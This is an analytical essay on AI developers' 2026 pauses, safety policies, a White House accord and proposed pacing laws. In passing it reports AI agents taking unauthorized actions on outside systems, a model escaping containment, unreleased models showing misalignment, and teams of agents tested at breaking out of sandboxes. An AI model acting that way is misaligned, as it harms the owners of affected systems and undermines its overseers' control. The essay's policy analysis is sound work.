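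Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. The November open letter against Anthropic later included the policy change among its complaints. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and critics say Anthropic withdrew its promise just before that point.

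Anthropic's own text partly supports them. The company wrote that a situation where it would pause alone while careless rivals continued had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up, and it changed the promise because it expected to face that choice. It used its normal procedure and published the new text, so it did not break the policy as it would have by secretly training a forbidden model. Changing a promise openly is also better than breaking it during a crisis. But since 2023, investors, recruits and legislators had given Anthropic credit for a commitment that would hold under pressure, and Anthropic changed it before the pressure was at its worst.

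The argument that pausing alone helps the least careful developers resembles Amodei's case for staying at the front. Both arguments are weaker against a short delay than against a complete stop of unknown length, which the old policy could have required.

But this argument does not show why Anthropic had to give up pausing as the default. The 2024 version already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without protection. Anthropic now says its earlier policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did, which overlooks that exception. Before February, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it may continue unless it has a clear lead or all its serious rivals are careful. Under both versions, it does not have to stop alone while others race, but only the old one required it to hold back when it was unsure about its rivals.

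A better defence is that the old rule could have distorted the company's judgement. Staff who know that one finding will halt the business have a strong reason not to reach it, and may end up calling weak safeguards adequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go ahead even if its models are dangerous in absolute terms, but it promises to admit the danger in a risk report. The public would learn more from such a report than from a false assurance, but the report would not slow the company down.

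Semafor quotes a member of Anthropic's board defending the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. His plan would have failed if he could have untied himself once they began to sing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed.

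Mascellino describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

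None of these four layers limits the pace of development. A company could satisfy all of them while training larger models as fast as its chips allowed. If an auditor found that the controls were failing, the board committee would have to make sure they were fixed, but the layers would not require the company to stop training in the meantime.

The duties do not depend on rivals either. No company may wait for another to hire an auditor first, or dismiss its own because another has. The commitments also hold whether or not Congress later turns the measures into law. They are unconditional in form, but they are easy to make because hiring an auditor does not let a competitor get ahead. They are also hard to enforce. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed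 up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must form its internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before settling the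 standards those auditors could hold them to.

Independent audits could still make conditional promises easier to keep by supplying the evidence they depend on. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards once it has strong evidence that those competitors have contained the risk, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless. But under the accord, each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so Anthropic would learn what OpenAI's auditor had found only if OpenAI shared it.

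## What companies did without waiting for rivals

Few of the written policies in force in 2026 obliged a developer to slow down if its rivals did not. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work that year anyway, without an agreement between them or a law requiring it. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents acted on outside computer systems without permission.

Developers had delayed models before, and not always because of danger. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after training ended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. In 2024 Anthropic delayed Opus 3.5 without setting a new date or giving a safety reason. The Decoder reported Amodei as saying that the hardest parts of building a model are usually things like software development and speed, and that a model's "personality" can change unpredictably between versions. Ordinary problems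 like these could also cause a delay that a company attributes to caution.

### Selling a model to fewer people

In April 2026 Anthropic did not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

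Everybody else waited about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. The Decoder described it as the first public model in the Mythos class. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

A restricted release costs a company sales but doesn't slow development. Anthropic could go on training new models, and a developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers might even gain on its rivals. Despite the lost sales, Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, compared with $6.7 billion at OpenAI, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

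By August OpenAI was also giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This may be the kind of imitation Amodei hopes for, but by then the federal government had also set up a voluntary review of new models, which could have prompted the change instead.

### Two pauses in one summer

OpenAI went further in August and slowed development itself. On the 7th it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. On the 18th it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting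 with safety research. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI partly kept its written promise to halt development at the Critical level. It stopped much of the work but continued some Astra training under tighter security. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was also rewriting its safety framework. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

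Altman said in August that OpenAI would still release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, as Liu noted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after deciding that the model might be dangerous enough to need special controls.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders can estimate only small parts of that cost. Experts told Forlini's magazine that the computing needed to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In the second quarter, OpenAI took in about $15 million every five hours.

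The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so every five chips doing that work need one more to check them. A developer that had a fixed number of chips and monitored all its work would lose a sixth of its capacity, which is equivalent to stopping for almost nine weeks a year. The real loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but it will continue for as long as the monitoring does.

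No outsider vouched for the pause or for the decision to end it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined what had gone wrong in July. In October they also published a pilot review, carried out earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

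Anthropic's first public position, on 14 August, was that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI made its announcement four days later. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. It also suspended outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Most of the training had resumed by September. Product teams stopped developing new features, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return only after meeting set security goals. Anthropic also brought in METR for an independent review.

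Anthropic paused after incidents it had disclosed in July, so its pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's. It may also have overlapped with the statement that no pause was necessary. The statement and the pause are compatible, because switching off some training environments is a smaller step than pausing a model. But for two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, anyone relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI was slowing alone. If OpenAI had promised to slow only when Anthropic did, it would have seen no reason to start.

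### The September halt

After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI halted more of its work, suspending training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume after checking its repairs and finishing another round of simulated attacks on its own defences. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one with better alignment.

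Training resumed on 1 October, so the halt lasted no more than eleven days. It was shorter than the August pause but broader. OpenAI had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed previously unknown flaws to fix. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, BNN Bloomberg reported, so for three weeks a rival relying on its announcements could have believed that the halt was still in force.

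In August, a rival could have not known that a pause was under way, and in October it could have thought a pause was continuing after it had ended. Either mistake would matter to a company willing to slow down only while others did.

### Anthropic's measures in November

Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's next delay came closer to this. Amodei wrote on 30 November that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had caused it.

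Amodei described four measures, and the six-week delay applied only to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Much of the coverage described the measures as a pause in releasing a model, including Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

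| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better filters against misuse |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | No date given | More testing, monitoring and controls |
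| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | Nothing further |

None of these measures stops Anthropic from selling its existing models or training them further. The company also gave up some of its model-building staff. Dozens of technical employees had already left model-building and related teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them. That is about 2 per cent of the company's 5,000 employees, but probably a much larger share of the people who build its models.

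The 14-day wait is the measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI's own help explained much of the difference, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a developer finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model from its capabilities researchers about 15 per cent of the time, and they can use the previous one meanwhile. A 90-day wait would keep them a generation behind.

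Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does not reduce sales immediately, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and take in almost $8 billion in six weeks at its third-quarter rate. It will lose sales later if a rival's better model draws customers away.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. If the delay caused the rise, it was weak as a costly signal, because investors rewarded the company for it. But Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend. Investors may have bought because of the rumours, despite the delay.

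Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could in principle confirm that the training run has not begun. OpenAI's response is not yet clear. Its leaders published their own proposal for shared limits on the same day, too soon for it to be a considered reply.

### The race in the same months

Both companies kept competing around and during these pauses.

| 2026 | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
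| April to June | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and files a draft for a share offering |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some reinforcement learning | Anthropic's annualised revenue passes $65 billion |
| September and October | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models and abandons one run | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and resumes frontier training on 1 October |
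| November | Anthropic announces its delays | Anthropic raises $81 billion by selling shares |

OpenAI was under financial pressure when it paused in August. Its revenue had grown by 18 per cent between the first and second quarters, Liu reports, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic faster. Nick Moës, head of the AI policy group The Future Society, warned that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing while others did not, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He concluded that any pause had to cover the whole industry.

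Anthropic was taking in more money but had also promised to spend far more. A securities filing of 2 November showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company can meet such bills after a six-week delay, but it might not be able to if it slowed for two years while rivals took its customers. Each new contract for chips therefore makes a long unilateral slowdown harder.

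These figures show that neither company treated its pauses as the start of a general slowdown. The pauses may still have been sincere, since a company that sincerely supported slowing down only if its rivals did would also have kept racing.

### Other reasons to pause

A shortage of computing power could explain some of the restraint. A developer without enough chips might put off a large training run, use its chips to serve customers, and describe the delay as caution. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so it was probably short of capacity. This explanation fits the November delay better than OpenAI's pauses, since OpenAI introduced monitoring that uses more computing power. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how it used the chips reserved for pretraining during the six weeks.

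Another possible cause is a training run that had gone badly. Some readers quoted by Liu wondered whether developers would start using "paused for safety" as a standard excuse for disappointing runs, which outsiders could not tell apart from real caution. Safety concerns and disappointing results largely overlapped in OpenAI's September halt, when the company abandoned a run because of how the model had behaved. Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. A model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so even a company that cared only about profit would want to fix it.

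Anthropic's November delay cannot have been a response to trouble in the postponed run, because that run had not started. But Anthropic may have given up less than it seemed. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. That seems likely if Anthropic secretly trained the model, but an insider would find it harder to object to a delay made partly for safety and partly because it suited the company's schedule.

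Publicity is a plausible motive, since Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's pause in the summer does not fit this motive well, because the company kept quiet even when a publication ran a headline that its rival had "blinked first". The November delay is easier to explain as publicity, because it came twelve days after the critics' statement against Anthropic, but it was too late to raise the price of the share offering.

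Companies also need to impress their own staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left, as had two other people who had led safety work. Keeping staff is a selfish reason to pause, but a pause will keep them only if employees who can see the company's work believe it is real.

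Fear of regulation could have influenced both companies. In August, members of Congress were calling for new controls on AI, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. By September, the Senate was investigating OpenAI. Anthropic's delay runs until January, when a new Congress takes its seats, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) linked Amodei's essay to the coming change of power in Washington. A company might hope that showing restraint would make legislators less strict. In his essay, however, Amodei asked for a law stricter than his company's own practice, which fits an attempt to influence regulation better than an attempt to avoid it.

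Real caution is still the simplest explanation for the summer pauses. Both companies had just seen their agents take unauthorised actions, and both stopped the kinds of work most closely connected with the problem. But almost any competent company would have done that much. The November delay is better evidence of Anthropic's motives because no accident forced it, although it is also the hardest to separate from scheduling, publicity and politics.

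### How far one company can go alone

The pauses show that a frontier developer can slow some of its work without its rivals' agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, and both are still among the leading developers. The pauses don't disprove Leo Gao's claim that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, because nobody stopped altogether. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic had argued in June only that a lone pause would accomplish much less than a joint one. That could be true even of a pause that does the company little harm. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the November delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days.

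The length of a pause matters because a developer with a lead can slow down for a while before a rival passes it. Every dated pause in 2026 was shorter than the few months that usually separate the American developers, so none of them shows what happens to a company that slows down long enough to be overtaken.

The companies' summer pauses probably overlapped, and OpenAI had lost more time in September by the time Anthropic announced its delay. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now proposing. He also thought that Chinese developers had fallen further behind. If he is right, Anthropic could delay without losing its place, and its decision looks more like a conditional slowdown than a unilateral one.

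Anthropic's waiting period is a rough measure of the difference between acting alone and acting together. Amodei wants a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference is consistent with a company that would do more if its rivals had to do the same, but equally with one that wanted credit for a small sacrifice and expected the law to fail.

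Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not accepting a fixed delay. OpenAI's conditions for restarting in September followed that principle, but OpenAI also judged whether it had met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions.

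Anthropic has to make the next of these decisions in January. Amodei says he may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it did so while OpenAI trained its next model at full speed, it would give up more of its competitive position than either company has so far. If it starts the training run on schedule, outsiders will need the evaluators' help to know whether the safeguards were ready or the company was just unwilling to wait any longer.

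## What companies asked of governments

A company that wants every developer to slow down should support rules that would slow every developer, including itself. A company that says it can't slow down alone because rivals would get ahead can't use that reason to oppose such a law, since the law would slow its rivals too and supporting the bill doesn't give them a lead while legislators debate it.

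### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic published a proposed law on testing frontier models in June 2026 and said it would spend money to promote it. In an essay released alongside it, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. His second pacing essay, in November, asked for much more. Lifland quotes the wording of the first four of its five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them all:

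1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
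3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer must admit outside assessors, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company must wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Risk assessments and evaluators would not by themselves slow anyone down, and testing would do so only if the government used its power to block a model. Congress could therefore pass a large part of Amodei's plan without slowing AI development.

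Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks the government should have the power to block models, even though its decisions would be contested. But he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research to the thresholds in the fifth principle. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its capabilities.

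### The waiting period

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to allow. He would use the waiting period to draw a line between them. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

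Suppose Alder finishes a much better model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers could not use that model to improve Alder's next one until 30 April, but they could keep using the previous model. Alder could also sell the new model and use it for safety research, because the rule restricts only work on the capabilities of future frontier models.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". If it applied only to improvements of at least 10 per cent, Alder could make five successive improvements of 8 per cent and end up with a model 47 per cent better without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. The law would also have to cover customers. Otherwise Alder could sell its new model to Cedar on 2 March, and Cedar could use it for research that Alder's staff were not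 yet allowed to do.

This rule would probably burden Anthropic at least as much as its rivals. A wait most affects a company whose models already speed up its research, as METR believes Anthropic's do, and a company well behind the frontier would not have to wait. Proposing the rule is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than supporting one it already follows, even though its own voluntary wait is only 14 days.

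### OpenAI's vaguer request

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that developers could cross only with proven safeguards. They named no threshold, enforcer or law, which leaves legislators little to act on. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Downes goes too far, because a requirement to prove that safeguards work would be a real limit if somebody other than the developer judged the proof. Amodei's fifth principle is very similar, but he would give a government the power to stop a company that failed, while OpenAI does not say who would. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by endorsing that power or proposing another enforcer.

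### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He argued that the two companies are the frontier, so the easiest way for them not to build superintelligence is to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

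He then said they should stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. He also said they should stop calling METR independent when, in his view, it had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he concluded, "we’ll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

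*AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises an interview in which Sacks described the frontier as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that making safe products was a company's basic duty and did not entitle it to exemptions from antitrust law or liability. If he is right about the duopoly, a slowdown by those two companies would cover most of the American frontier, and they would have less reason to wait for others.

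Some critics of big business share part of his suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Sacks is right that each company can slow down without a law. But his challenge contains a contradiction, because an agreement between two competitors not to build a product might break antitrust law. He had also warned that adversaries would catch up if American companies slowed down, so he probably did not want them to accept the challenge.

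### How well the replies answer it

Altman came closest to accepting the challenge when he said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. He also thought the shift towards safety would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

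Altman's reply addresses the complaint that companies were using the law as an excuse for inaction. It also sets a standard for judging OpenAI, because a company that says it can act alone cannot later blame Congress if it doesn't. OpenAI did halt some training that month, but only after an accident. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, was easier to keep.

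In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype or regulatory capture. That shows only that he knew about the accusation. His November essay gives a better answer. A company looking for legal protection would have asked for compliance with regulation to shield it from product liability, but Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

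Amodei has not fully answered Sacks's main point, that companies should slow down first. Anthropic has delayed a training run and adopted a short waiting period, but it is leaving the longer wait to a law. Amodei has warned that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could become vastly more capable in that time. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to do more before a law exists, unless slowing down alone would achieve very little.

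Under Amodei's second principle, government agencies would test models themselves or license others to do it. This is a practical answer to Sacks's doubts about METR, because Anthropic would not be choosing its own examiner. The licensing agency would still have to find experts independent of the companies, which may be difficult in a small field.

Product liability, which Sacks prefers, also has a weakness. Suppose Alder is worth $1 trillion and is considering a release that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But Alder can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it would still profit from the release if it expected to earn $20 billion. Mowshowitz similarly calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. Europe will soon provide some evidence, as its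 strict liability rules will cover standalone software from 9 December, Constantin notes.

### President Trump's first response

Amodei's September plan needed help from a government that did not share his alarm. President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026). By 14 September he was insisting that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

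Two weeks later the President signed the voluntary White House Accord, which did not limit the pace of development. So in September a company could call for binding federal limits with little risk that they would be imposed. By the end of November such a call was more likely to have an effect, because Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats might push a bill through, although the White House could still resist it.

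### What the companies did about earlier bills

Earlier lobbying is useful evidence because the companies took their positions before slowing down became a popular cause. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 came closest to a law that could have forced a developer to hold back a model. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and not release any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

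OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks the bill addressed. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

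Critics who say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills are right about SB 1047, although Anthropic viewed the final text more favourably than its main rivals did. In 2024 Anthropic objected to strong enforcement before harm occurred, but in 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block a training run. The greater danger he now sees would explain the change, but legislators have reason to check whether Anthropic still supports that power once a bill spells it out.

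California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European rules. A trade association that represents Google and Meta lobbied against it. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a framework. None of the law's requirements would stop a company from racing its competitors.

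New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly, was similar in its final form. Jack Clark of Anthropic had worried that an earlier version was too broad and might burden smaller companies. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support and asked for a federal standard.

The companies differed more clearly over preemption, a federal law that prevents states from making their own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without a federal safety law to replace it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. OpenAI and Google had asked the administration that March to override state rules, and lobbyists for Google and Meta reportedly supported the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

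A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down could still prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but that aim is much harder to reconcile with removing the state rules without replacing them. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety, though he would accept federal preemption of state rules on subjects such as content labelling.

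### Whose money

Political donations show which of these positions a company or its leaders care about enough to pay for. The table lists large donations and commitments reported by early 2026, not totals for the whole election.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards | $20 million in February 2026 |
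| Meta | The company's | Its own political groups, which mainly support industry-friendly candidates in state elections | About $65 million by February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Their own | Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework and fights stricter state rules | $25 million in 2025, with another $25 million pledged for 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million in 2025 |
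| Elon Musk | His own | Republican candidates and groups, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI rules | More than $250 million in 2024, and $10 million for a Senate candidate in January 2026 |

Companies also pay lobbyists directly. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying and Google more than $10 million, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's and Google's totals cover many subjects besides AI, such as privacy, advertising and competition.

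Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are the hardest to reconcile with his later statements. In November 2025 the group chose Bores, a congressional candidate, as its first target because of the RAISE Act. A year later Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits on AI. He may have changed his mind during 2026, as others did, or he may want strong national limits and dislike state ones. He could show which is true by asking the group to campaign for a federal law that contained such limits. OpenAI was not the donor, so the donations are better evidence of its president's views than of the company's, but he is one of the people who would decide whether OpenAI slows down.

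Anthropic's $20 million donation fits its public position better, but the amount is small relative to the company's revenue, and candidates who support safeguards do not necessarily support a slowdown.

### The regulatory capture argument

Regulation can help a large company by costing its smaller rivals proportionately more. Legally required audits costing $10 million a year, for example, would take about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million a year. This argument appears in the Patriot Post's article under the name of Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, who says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the article. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, adds that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps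 growing extremely fast.

How far this applies to Anthropic depends on which companies a law covers. In October Sacks complained about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, that much computing would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups could afford that, and more will as chips improve. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Amodei's November principles include that limit, so the two men may be closer on this point than their public argument suggests.

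In July Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to restrict competition by having Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, labelled as products of intellectual property theft. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his warning that the labelling would harm American companies that build on these models, such as Thinking Machines. Acting against theft may be justified, but a rule about open models would put little burden on Anthropic, which sells access to its own models, so supporting it is no evidence that Anthropic would accept limits on itself.

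Companies may also support a moderate law to avoid something worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining in June that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A predictable federal law could appeal to them even if they did not want to slow down. By September, companies also had to consider Senator Sanders's proposal for a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

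Amodei's refusal to trade regulation for immunity from lawsuits or state laws counts against this explanation in his case, because a company trying to escape stricter rules would want both kinds of immunity. But Scientific American noted that Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI only days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy.

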